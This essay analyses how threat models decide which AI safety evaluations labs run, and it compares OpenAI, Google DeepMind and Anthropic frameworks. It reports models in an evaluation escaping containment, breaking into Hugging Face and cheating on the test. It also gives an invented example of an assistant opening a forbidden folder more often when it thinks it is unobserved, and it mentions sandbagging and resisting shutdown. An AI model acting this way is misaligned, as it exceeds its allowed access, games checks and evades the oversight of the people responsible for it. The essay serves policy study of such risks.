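# How the choice of threat model shapes which AI safety evaluations are run

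## What a threat model is and how it becomes a test

An AI safety evaluation is a planned test for harm that an AI system could do, or could help somebody do. The result is evidence about whether people can use the system safely, and under what conditions. The companies that build large language models run many of these tests before a major release, and government institutes and outside research groups run more. The same model can write software, discuss a rash, plan a holiday and operate a computer, so it could go wrong in more ways than anyone can test. Testers therefore have to start by describing the harms they are worried about.

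A threat model is a statement of who or what could cause harm with an AI system, by what steps, and how bad the harm would be. The term comes from computer security, where engineers list likely attackers and their likely routes before deciding what to defend. AI companies mostly use it more narrowly. METR, a nonprofit that builds tests of dangerous AI abilities, compared twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks, which are their published policies on which severe risks they test for and what they do about the results. Its report, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), defines threat models as plausible pathways from the most advanced systems to catastrophe. Meta's definition, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is narrower still. It concerns "how different threat actors could leverage frontier AI" to bring about specific catastrophic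 outcomes. Under this definition, the path to harm always starts with a person, which excludes a model that does damage without being told to and a chatbot that gives a teenager terrible advice. Anyone working strictly from it has little reason to build a test for either.

The word "test" also covers four measurements that are easily confused, and all four can be applied to one task, such as breaking into a company's server. A capability test measures whether a model can do it at all. Testers try hard to draw the ability out, a process called elicitation, by switching off refusals, supplying hacking tools and allowing many attempts. A propensity test leaves the model free to choose and counts how often it breaks in without being asked. A safeguard test assumes the model has the ability and measures how well the refusals, filters and account checks around it hold up against a determined attacker.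 A reliability test measures how consistently the model does the job correctly across repeated runs, varied inputs and changed conditions, which is important to a security firm that uses the model to probe clients' servers.

Nobody can infer one of these from another. Carter Musheno makes this point about two of them in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A misaligned model departs from what its developers and users intended. A model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous without being misaligned, while one that breaks rules in a clumsy effort to help may be misaligned but harmless.

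Official rules don't give the four equal weight. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in the passage METR reproduces, requires companies to define tiers for each systemic risk, the EU's term for a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Companies must define the tiers by what a model can do and may also include what it tends to do.

### From a feared harm to a decision

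*Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), a talk by METR's policy director, briefly describes how a threat model becomes a test. A company names a specific threat model, states how it will test for it, and states what protections it would need if a model turned out to have the dangerous ability. Painter likes this approach because people who disagree about the speed of AI progress can all agree to it. Someone who thinks the dangerous abilities are decades away should have no objection, since in that case the tests would never trigger anything. That seems right about the triggers, but a sceptic can still object to which threat models are chosen, because staff who spend the year building pathogen tests can't spend it building other tests.

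The full chain has seven links: the harm, the source of the harm, the missing ability, a proxy task, the test conditions, a threshold and a decision. Biological weapons are a good example because eleven of the twelve companies in METR's comparison cover them in some form.

A threat model has to name a specific harm, because a tester can't build a test from "misuse of biology" alone. Meta's framework divides chemical and biological danger into three outcomes: known medium-impact weapons spread to people of low or moderate skill, skilled groups obtain high-impact weapons equivalent to known agents, or skilled groups develop agents with new properties. These would need quite different tests, mainly because the attackers differ. CSIS describes each would-be attacker as starting with some of the money, expertise, materials, premises and staff needed to make the harm feasible. AI adds to what the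 attacker already has. The same model can therefore make a large difference to a laboratory that lacks one piece of know-how, but hardly any to a novice who lacks everything else. Anthropic accordingly has one threshold for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and a separate one for state weapons programmes with moderate resources.

Next, testers have to work out which step toward the harm an attacker can't yet complete. A clear explanation of uranium enrichment does not supply centrifuges, so a test of how well a model explains enrichment could measure something that was never the obstacle. Google DeepMind's method includes this analysis. It traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then sets its thresholds at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to take one of those paths.

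Testers can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they need a safe proxy task. Painter reports that companies often ask METR which evaluations can serve as proxies for which thresholds. Choosing a proxy is probably the least reliable step in turning a threat model into a test. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what its designers want it to measure. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives an example from research on how persuasive language models are. In some tests, people talked with a model and then reported whether they believed a claim. In others, the model tried to get them to give a £20 bonus to charity. People give money to charity anyway, and the researchers acknowledged that success at either task is weak evidence that a model could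 talk someone into a dangerous act. Biology has the same gap between writing a laboratory protocol and completing the laboratory work, which CSIS treats as separate achievements with separate evidence.

Test conditions are what the testers hold fixed: the tools, the time allowed, the skill of the user, the amount of elicitation and, most importantly, the comparison. Uplift is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with the AI than with the tools they would otherwise have, so it depends on which tools those are. OpenAI compares with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. Meta looks for threat scenarios that a model would "uniquely enable". If a new model gives a novice exactly as much help as chatbots that anyone can already download, that help counts in full under OpenAI's baseline but arguably not at all under Meta's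 wording. Two companies could therefore run the same experiment, get the same result and report opposite conclusions without misreporting anything.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a company says it will add safeguards or hold a model back. Most companies define theirs with words like "meaningful" and "significantly". Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young, whereas xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, rely much more on benchmark scores. A finding that a model is below the threshold is an argument from inability. Painter says this argument requires testers to keep raising the difficulty until the model fails, and to demonstrate that those failures show the upper limit of its real ability. Exploring what a model can do doesn't establish that limit, but companies easily confuse the two in their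 public documents. Painter also warned in early 2025 that the argument was getting harder to make, because models were catching up with even the day-long research tasks that METR had spent months designing.

The last step is deciding what to do with the test result. If a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level, the company commits to putting adequate safeguards in place before release. At "Critical", it also commits to safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A test whose result can delay or block a release is a gating test. The results of other tests are only reported. By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development, so some frameworks contain no explicit stop even though they were written for severe risks.

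The choice of actor shapes all the later choices. If the actor changes from "a novice with a science degree" to "the model itself", the missing ability, the proxy and the threshold all have to change. So does the comparison group, because there is no longer a novice to put in a control group.

### Weapon, infrastructure, product, agent

Most people who write a threat model start with a sense of what kind of thing AI is. This framing makes some threat models easy to think of and others easy to overlook. Four framings recur in policy documents.

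Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, give the fullest version of AI as a weapon. They argue that the familiar comparisons with electricity, ordinary software and the printing press don't convey the danger to national security. They prefer to compare AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which has civilian uses but can also kill on a mass scale. Under the policy they draw from this comparison, governments would track AI chips as they track uranium, and companies would guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as states guard weapons secrets. AI developers would watch for malicious users much as DNA synthesis firms screen orders for known pathogens. A tester working from this threat model would measure how much closer a model brings a terrorist group or a hostile state to doing something it could not do before.

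A threat model for critical infrastructure doesn't need an attacker. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a planning note from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, starts from power plants, utilities and industrial control systems whose operators want to use AI. These operators need systems that behave deterministically (the same input gives the same output), lose performance gradually under stress, and fall back to a safe state when they fail. The note's examples include plant monitors that check whether conditions have drifted outside the range that engineers verified. The note also calls for robustness against hostile inputs, but its main concern is unreliability, because even a brilliant model is a bad component if it fails unpredictably one per cent of the time.

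Product safety law starts with the injured customer. The EU's new product liability directive (Council of the EU, 2024) treats software as a product. A product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect or than the law requires, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and a court may ease the burden of proof on a claimant who faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove that defence for some products. Better public tests make the defence harder to establish.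 A Green member of the European Parliament used the same framing when comparing harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

The fourth framing treats AI as an agent that is itself the source of harm. The other three tend to leave this out because they place the danger in a malicious user, a technical failure or a defect in something a customer bought. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, have sharpened the European argument over who should answer for harm, including harm during testing and before any commercial release, when there may be no customer or product on sale. The best-known case came to light on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity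 evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. By OpenAI's preliminary account, as CSIS relays it, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The harm came from the models' own actions, not from a terrorist's instructions or a worn-out component. The evaluation belonged to the weapon framing because it measured hacking ability, and such a test does not examine what models might do with that ability on their own.

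Real documents mix these framings. Hendrycks and colleagues draw nuclear comparisons, but they also list loss of control over AI as a separate threat, beside rival states and terrorists. A US Department of Homeland Security framework for critical infrastructure mixes framings too. Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) describes the framework as voluntary, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) lists its three categories as attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures of design and implementation. Company frameworks are also mixed, so the table only roughly sorts six of the lists that METR compiled in December 2025. For instance, automated AI research is in the agent column because the main worry there is a model that does most of the work by itself.

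| Company | AI as a weapon | AI as an agent | AI as a product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber operations | Automated AI research | None listed |
| Google DeepMind | The same weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Automated AI research; misalignment | None listed |
| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | None listed | None listed |
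| xAI | Malicious use, including cyber and mass-casualty weapons | Loss of control | None listed |
| Cohere | Malware; child sexual exploitation | None listed | Discriminatory outputs; insecure code |
| NVIDIA | Cyberattacks; mass-casualty weapons; persuasion and manipulation | None listed | Unlawful discrimination at scale |

There is no infrastructure column because it would be almost empty. None of the twelve companies lists a system that simply fails at its job, unless Cohere's insecure code counts.

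### "AI as Normal Technology"

Another view cuts across all four framings, and readers often mistake it for the product framing. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI today, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. They argue that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policy or technical breakthroughs. Their examples of other normal technologies are electricity and the internet. In the conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) had to repeat that "normal" does not mean AI is comparable to hammers and toothbrushes.

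Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on how technology spreads, which they separate into four stages: invention, when researchers find new methods; innovation, when companies turn methods into usable products; adoption, when a person or firm decides to use one; and diffusion, when use spreads through society and organisations rearrange themselves around it. Each stage has its own speed limit, and faster invention does not remove the later limits. Factories had electric power for decades before it did much for productivity, because the gains came only after owners redesigned the factory floor. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but that use took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, summarises this as a long causal chain between a gain in capability and an effect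 on society, with many points where people can intervene.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "capability-reliability gap", in which a system can do something impressive well before anyone can depend on it. Self-driving cars took two decades to close that gap. They also doubt that testers can find the danger of misuse inside a model. A request for a persuasive email could come from a phisher or a marketer, and only the attacker's own software holds the whole plan, so they consider mail filters, browser warnings and staff training better defences. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. If AI is a normal technology, they think slower and broader harms, such as entrenched discrimination, lost jobs and concentrated power, deserve more attention than catastrophe. For accidents with otherwise harmless applications,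 they prefer a comparison with nuclear power to one with nuclear weapons. They reject the nonproliferation policy that Hendrycks and colleagues want because they think it concentrates power, and they favour resilience, society's capacity to absorb surprises.

Product law deals with one defective product and one injured person, so none of this fits inside it. A product can meet every reasonable expectation of safety and still put thousands of people out of work as it spreads through an economy. "Normal technology" is a claim about that spread. It also covers weapons and agents, as problems that institutions already know something about, and it is compatible with very capable AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and treat alignment as one defence in a broad portfolio.

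The Hugging Face break-in fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They locate risks at deployment rather than development, and they expect a system to prove itself on minor tasks long before anyone trusts it with important ones. In this case, models that were still under test damaged an outside company. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably reply that they already recommend stronger containment and better-defended targets. That reply has some merit, since Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, according to CSIS. But a policy of monitoring mainly the deployment stage would have focused on the wrong stage. Narayanan makes an exception for discontinuities such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI, but the break-in happened without one.

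### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to release an office assistant, a model that reads email, searches files, fills in forms and chats with whoever opens it. Every number below is invented.

A team that thinks of AI as a weapon recruits 200 novices, gives them a safe stand-in for a harmful task, and lets half of them use an AI assistant. Two of the 100 without the assistant succeed, compared with 8 of the 100 who have it. The uplift is 6 percentage points, or a fourfold increase, and the report will sound more alarming if its headline uses the second figure. Because the groups are small, the standard 95% interval for the uplift is wide, running from roughly zero to 12 points. A real attacker may also later find a better way to prompt the assistant than the team did, so the team removes refusals, adds tools and looks for the most that the model can contribute.

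An electricity company wants the same assistant to process maintenance orders. Each order takes 20 steps, and the assistant gets each step right 99.5% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody catches them, it gets about 90% of orders right (0.995^20). At 2,000 orders a day, about 190 would fail. To get 99% of orders right, the assistant would need to get about 99.95% of steps right, a tenfold cut in errors. The uplift study would not help here. The company's engineers care about the worst performance they have to plan for, and whether failures are spread out or happen together.

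The consumer team counts conversations. Suppose one in 10,000 goes badly wrong, for instance by encouraging someone in a crisis to stop taking their medication. At 50 million conversations a week, that makes 5,000 harmful ones. A test of 1,000 typical conversations would miss the problem about nine times in ten, and the team would need roughly 30,000 clean conversations in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000. Even then, the team couldn't tell from the rate how the harm was distributed. The 5,000 conversations could involve 5,000 different people, or most of them could involve a few hundred unwell people who talk to the assistant every night.

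For the agent test, the company gives the assistant 1,000 tasks that it could finish faster by opening a folder its instructions put off limits. The assistant opens the folder in 3 tasks (0.3%) when the prompt mentions that staff review the logs, and in 12 (1.2%) when the prompt suggests that nobody is looking. Both the higher rate and the gap between the two matter, because a company that tested only under visible supervision would have recorded 0.3%.

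So each framing needs a different statistic from the same model. The weapon test measures the most the model can do, the infrastructure test measures its worst performance, the product test measures how outcomes vary among users, and the agent test measures how it behaves unsupervised. An average benchmark score provides none of these. A change to the model can also affect the four results differently. If the company raises the assistant's reliability to 99.95% per step, the electricity company's daily failures drop from about 190 to about 20. The novices' task also has many steps, so more than 8 of them might finish it with the more reliable assistant.

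## How labs decide which risks to test for

A company that ran all four of those tests on its office assistant would still have to decide which results can delay the release. Companies make that decision in their frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each explain in a few sentences how they selected their risks. OpenAI's framework gives a rule for which risks to include, so it shows most clearly why one risk gets a test and another doesn't.

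### OpenAI's five criteria

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from a size. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set the bar this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that other parts of its safety work deal with smaller harms. A capability becomes a Tracked Category, which OpenAI measures before any release that might plausibly reach a threshold, if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

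1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track" the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area reaches the size above.
4. Net new: nobody can currently bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of attacker or at that cost, using existing tools (such as those of 2021) and no frontier AI.
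5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm as soon as it happens, or no feasible remedy exists.

Three capabilities meet the criteria: helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Five more are in a lower tier called Research Categories, for risks that could become severe but don't yet meet the criteria. They are nuclear and radiological weapons, autonomous replication and adaptation, long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), and undermining safeguards. Persuasion, which the previous version tracked, is in neither tier.

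OpenAI rarely says which criterion a rejected risk failed, so the right-hand column of this table is an inference from the wording of the criteria. The middle column gives OpenAI's stated reason.

| Risk | OpenAI's stated reason | Criteria it probably fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion | Needs solutions at a systemic or societal level; does not fit the criteria | Severe; instantaneous or irremediable |
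| Nuclear weapons | Essential knowledge is classified; physical barriers are high | Measurable; perhaps plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Threat model not yet mature enough | Plausible; measurable |
| Gradual social harm | None given | Measurable; instantaneous or irremediable |

OpenAI most likely ruled out persuasion because of severity, since it stresses its definition of severe harm in the same sentence that excludes persuasion. A persuasive chatbot could cause thousands of deaths only by changing what a great many people do. Speed also counts against including persuasion, because opinions usually shift over weeks and opponents can respond. Persuasion would probably still meet the "net new" criterion, which explicitly allows for scale and cost. In 2021 hardly anyone could have afforded a separate, tailored conversation with each of ten million voters.

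Nuclear risk is clearly severe, but OpenAI points out that the expertise needed for a working weapon is classified, and that a builder also needs fissile material and specialised equipment. It concludes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. For now, it trains its models to refuse high-risk weapons questions and runs a safeguard test of those refusals in place of a capability test.

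Autonomous replication means that a model survives, copies itself, resists shutdown and acquires resources. OpenAI's old framework grouped it with self-improvement and long-range autonomy under the name "Model Autonomy". OpenAI later split the group, keeping self-improvement on the tracked list and moving the other two to a lower tier. It also defined replication to include only cases where the model causes severe harm without using any capability that another Tracked Category covers. A model that hacks its way onto other people's servers therefore counts under cybersecurity. The remaining case, a model that spreads and causes severe harm without much hacking, is harder to picture and so harder to design a test for.

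Gradual social harm covers the slow, broad harms, such as lost jobs, that Narayanan and Kapoor put ahead of catastrophe. These harms could be large enough to meet OpenAI's dollar threshold. If AI cost a million people $60,000 a year each in wages for four years, the loss would be $240 billion. But the loss would build up slowly, and governments could respond with retraining or benefits, so it would be neither instantaneous nor clearly irremediable. Testing one model before release also couldn't detect the loss, because it depends on how thousands of employers use many models.

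The criteria leave a lot of room for judgement. OpenAI justifies tracking self-improvement by calling it plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, but also describes the danger as a "hard-to-track" acceleration with "hard-to-predict" consequences. This is difficult to reconcile with the rule that tests must closely track the harm. The harm is also indirect, since faster research hurts people only when a person or system uses the results. If self-improvement can qualify despite this, indirectness alone can't disqualify persuasion. The difference has to be that society can recover from propaganda but perhaps not from runaway AI research. That view is reasonable, but it is a judgement about society that testing a model can't confirm.

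How a lab groups risks also affects which ones it tests for. OpenAI tracks chemical and biological weapons as one category, and says it will prioritise the biological tests and use them as indicators for the whole category. An earlier version of the category covered all weapons of mass destruction, including nuclear weapons. If OpenAI had kept it, nuclear risk could have stayed on the tracked list, with biological tests as the indicator. The list would have looked more complete without any extra testing.

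### Persuasion before and after April 2025

In the 2023 beta version of its framework, OpenAI committed to building evaluations for each tracked risk, including persuasion, and to indicating the level of risk before and after safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety document published with the model, covers both frontier risk evaluations carried out under those rules and outside testers' attacks on the model.

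In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing for major deployments, its capability evaluations for each Tracked Category and its reasons for deciding to deploy. Persuasion is no longer a Tracked Category, so OpenAI can now choose whether to include a persuasion score in a system card.

OpenAI moved this work to other parts of the company. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI now handles persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave; through restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and through investigations of misuse, including influence operations. It also says OpenAI continues to study how persuasive its models are. Usage restrictions and investigations mostly take effect after release. OpenAI can use them to find a propaganda operation, but not to measure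 beforehand how much more effective a new model would make it.

OpenAI still tests some kinds of influence over users. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports six evaluations for users under 18, including one on emotional reliance. They use difficult examples drawn from real conversations and score how well the model follows OpenAI's standards for teenagers, such as not presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships. Astra scored higher than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on all six. These are product tests, because the person at risk is the customer. A persuasion test that treated the model as a potential weapon would measure what the customer could use it to do to other people. A model could score perfectly on emotional reliance and still be very good at writing propaganda for a client.

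The removal of persuasion from version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework drew mixed reactions, and support for it did not come only from the company's defenders. Fortune (2025) quoted critics of the change, including the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, but also an unnamed safety researcher who said that persuasion was hard to test before deployment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a generally harsh critique of version 2, supports dropping persuasion because it considers models' ability to manipulate and deceive a greater concern than their changing people's views, which was OpenAI's old focus.

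### Google DeepMind's treatment of manipulation

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026), Google DeepMind says it considers a wide range of risks, drawing on its own taxonomies, staff expertise and outside research, and then concentrates on the domains where early research suggests significant or severe risks are most likely. The framework doesn't list criteria a risk must meet to be included. It covers four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined domain for automated AI research and misalignment. Each has at least one Critical Capability Level, the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm, so far only for the weapons domain and for misalignment.

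Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in version 3.0, published in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. The new capability level describes a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, which could reasonably result in severe harm. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

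Google DeepMind tracks manipulation but accepts much of the case against doing so. In explaining how tightly it should guard the weights of a model with this capability, it cites the "lower velocity" of the harm and the viability of social defences. OpenAI uses similar considerations, in its fifth criterion, to decide whether to track a risk, while Google DeepMind uses them to decide how much security a tracked risk needs. Google DeepMind's approach seems better, because a slow harm can still be a large one, and a company can use less demanding safeguards for slower harms.

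It also led to tests. A company representative told Axios that Google DeepMind had developed a new suite of manipulation evaluations, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) described the method in March. Researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a baseline without AI or to one of two AI conditions, "non-explicit steering" and "explicit steering". Afterwards the researchers measure attitudes again, check whether behaviour has changed, run a survey and debrief everyone. They measure efficacy, or how well the manipulation works, and propensity, or how readily the model attempts it.

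Companies can measure manipulation in the ordinary sense. Under OpenAI's criterion, a test must also track the potential for severe harm, and changing a participant's mind in an experiment is far from causing a national crisis. The same experiment could therefore meet Google DeepMind's standard but not OpenAI's.

Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels automatically counts as acceptable for further development and deployment, on the grounds that it lacks the capabilities for the severe scenarios. This reasoning holds only for scenarios that somebody thought of, so a model could be accepted despite posing a risk left off the list. Google's other safety practices would still apply, but an outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the update as an improvement overall while finding that the framework relies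 on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, has a higher bar than OpenAI's but a vaguer one. "Catastrophic risk" refers to the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning without a numerical definition. The policy sets four thresholds:

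- significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- a substitute for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones
- AI systems with enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that they could plausibly carry out sabotage and make a later global catastrophe more likely
- automated research and development in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself

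None of the four is about cyberattacks or persuasion. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both track cyberattacks, and METR listed them among Anthropic's covered risks in December 2025. Anthropic says it also considers non-catastrophic risks important, and that its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts address other concerns. This resembles how OpenAI handles persuasion, which it addresses through rules for users and some research instead of its framework for catastrophic risks.

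Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, separate from its policy, which must include its criteria for deciding which catastrophic threat models to assess. Anthropic can therefore change its selection without issuing a new version of the policy, although every report must cover at least the four listed threats. This makes the selection easier to update but harder for outsiders to compare from year to year.

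### Which results can stop a release

OpenAI's procedure relies heavily on judgement to turn test scores into release decisions. OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on each covered model, and each test has a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and can ask for a deeper investigation, such as expert attacks on the model or a laboratory study. If the model has reached the High level, the group then judges whether the safeguards are good enough for release. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

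The threat model also determines which version of a model OpenAI tests. OpenAI uses a version that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, to approximate what an attacker could extract. It plans for fine-tuning (further training by the attacker) only where attackers would have the access to do it, for example because OpenAI is releasing the weights. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Fortune, criticised the new framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models.

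The next table sorts some of the tests by what they can do to a release.

| Company | Test | Effect of a bad result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Biological and cyber capability | Gating: safeguards must come before release, or during development at the Critical level |
| OpenAI | Research Categories | No fixed effect: can lead to stricter safeguards if a tracked threshold is also crossed |
| OpenAI | Emotional reliance and other under-18 tests | Reported: the framework attaches no threshold to them |
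| OpenAI | Alignment evaluations for Astra, since 2026 | Gating for internal use |
| Google DeepMind | All four domains, including manipulation | Gating: an internal body must accept the remaining risk before external release |
| Anthropic | The four catastrophic thresholds | Part of a risk assessment on which executives base their decision |

OpenAI may still act on a result that is only "reported". The company says it tests models on difficult everyday conversations to make sure their behaviour meets its "safety bar", and managers could delay a model that did badly. But they have not publicly promised to do so, and outsiders have no threshold to hold them to.

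A test result can also change how a lab develops and releases a model without keeping it off the market. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that many Astra workloads remained paused until they met stricter security requirements. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, as it announced in *Path to Astra*, and on 3 September it released the model with stronger safeguards. The test result delayed some of the work on Astra by weeks.

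Anthropic's written commitments to pause have become weaker. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of the policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations alone. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. It does promise to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision, but the board and a separate trust must also approve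 it if the case for it relies heavily on other companies' models already being dangerous.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also consider what competitors have released. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind can count the availability of similar models with weak safeguards as a reason its own release adds little risk. At all three companies, the same test result could therefore have different consequences depending on what other developers have released.

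### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025. It used 65 criteria drawn from established risk management in safety-critical industries, covering risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%, so almost half of the available marks were for things that no company had written down.

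Almost no company put a number on how much risk it would tolerate, specified the capability at which it would pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks. METR, however, counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting development, so the two groups presumably disagree about how specific such a condition has to be. OpenAI's old framework had a category for "unknown unknowns", but version 2 removed it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that this was the right decision because the category never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it anyway.

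These grades apply to written frameworks, which a company might exceed or ignore when it tests. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also replaced the versions that the researchers graded. The gap on unknown risks still matters, because a company that never searches beyond its current threat models has no reliable way to discover that it chose the wrong ones.

### The trouble with requiring measurability

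A rule that admits only measurable risks can be circular. OpenAI builds its most rigorous tests for Tracked Categories, but a risk can't become a Tracked Category until somebody has a good test for it. A risk that starts without a good test, such as nuclear weapons, may therefore go without one indefinitely, however severe it is.

OpenAI's response is a separate tier of risks called Research Categories. For each one, it promises to develop the threat model, invest in rigorous evaluations and share summaries of its findings where feasible. This is a reasonable response, though a partial one. A release requirement needs a test, and a bad test is arguably worse than none because a model that passes it looks safe. A separate tier also lets a company admit that it is worried about something it can't yet measure.

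OpenAI's promises to develop tests for its Research Categories have no deadlines, and its commitment to publish capability results covers only Tracked Categories. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that it is unclear whether or when OpenAI will measure the Research Categories at all. Nuclear risk and two kinds of autonomy lost tracked status in version 2 of the framework. The framework doesn't promise to develop tests for persuasion or gradual social harm, because they aren't Research Categories.

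The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence for the objection. In April 2025 OpenAI had defined long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". It left the category in the research tier, and fifteen months later its own models did something very similar. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Tracking long-range autonomy might not have prevented this, since OpenAI did track hacking ability. But OpenAI had described the threat in writing and still lacked a test whose result would have made it turn the monitoring on.

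A lab can also require evidence that a risk is absent, rather than evidence that it is present. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness when the company "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Uncertainty therefore counts towards extra safeguards, whereas under OpenAI's measurability criterion it keeps a risk off the tracked list. OpenAI takes the cautious approach in one case, where it may respond to possible sandbagging by assuming a conservative upper limit on the model's real ability. Applying this approach to every risk would be very expensive, because labs would have to pay for safeguards against the many harms that nobody can rule out.

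### Whether the framing or the test comes first

Under the rules of OpenAI's framework, the choice of which risks to track depends partly on which tests are available. In the April 2025 announcement, OpenAI describes its Tracked Categories as areas where it has "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". Anthropic does something similar within one of its thresholds. Automated research could be dangerous in energy, robotics or weapons development, but Anthropic says its evaluations will focus on AI research for now, partly because that field is "more tractable to assess". Another reason is that faster AI research could make every other threat arrive sooner.

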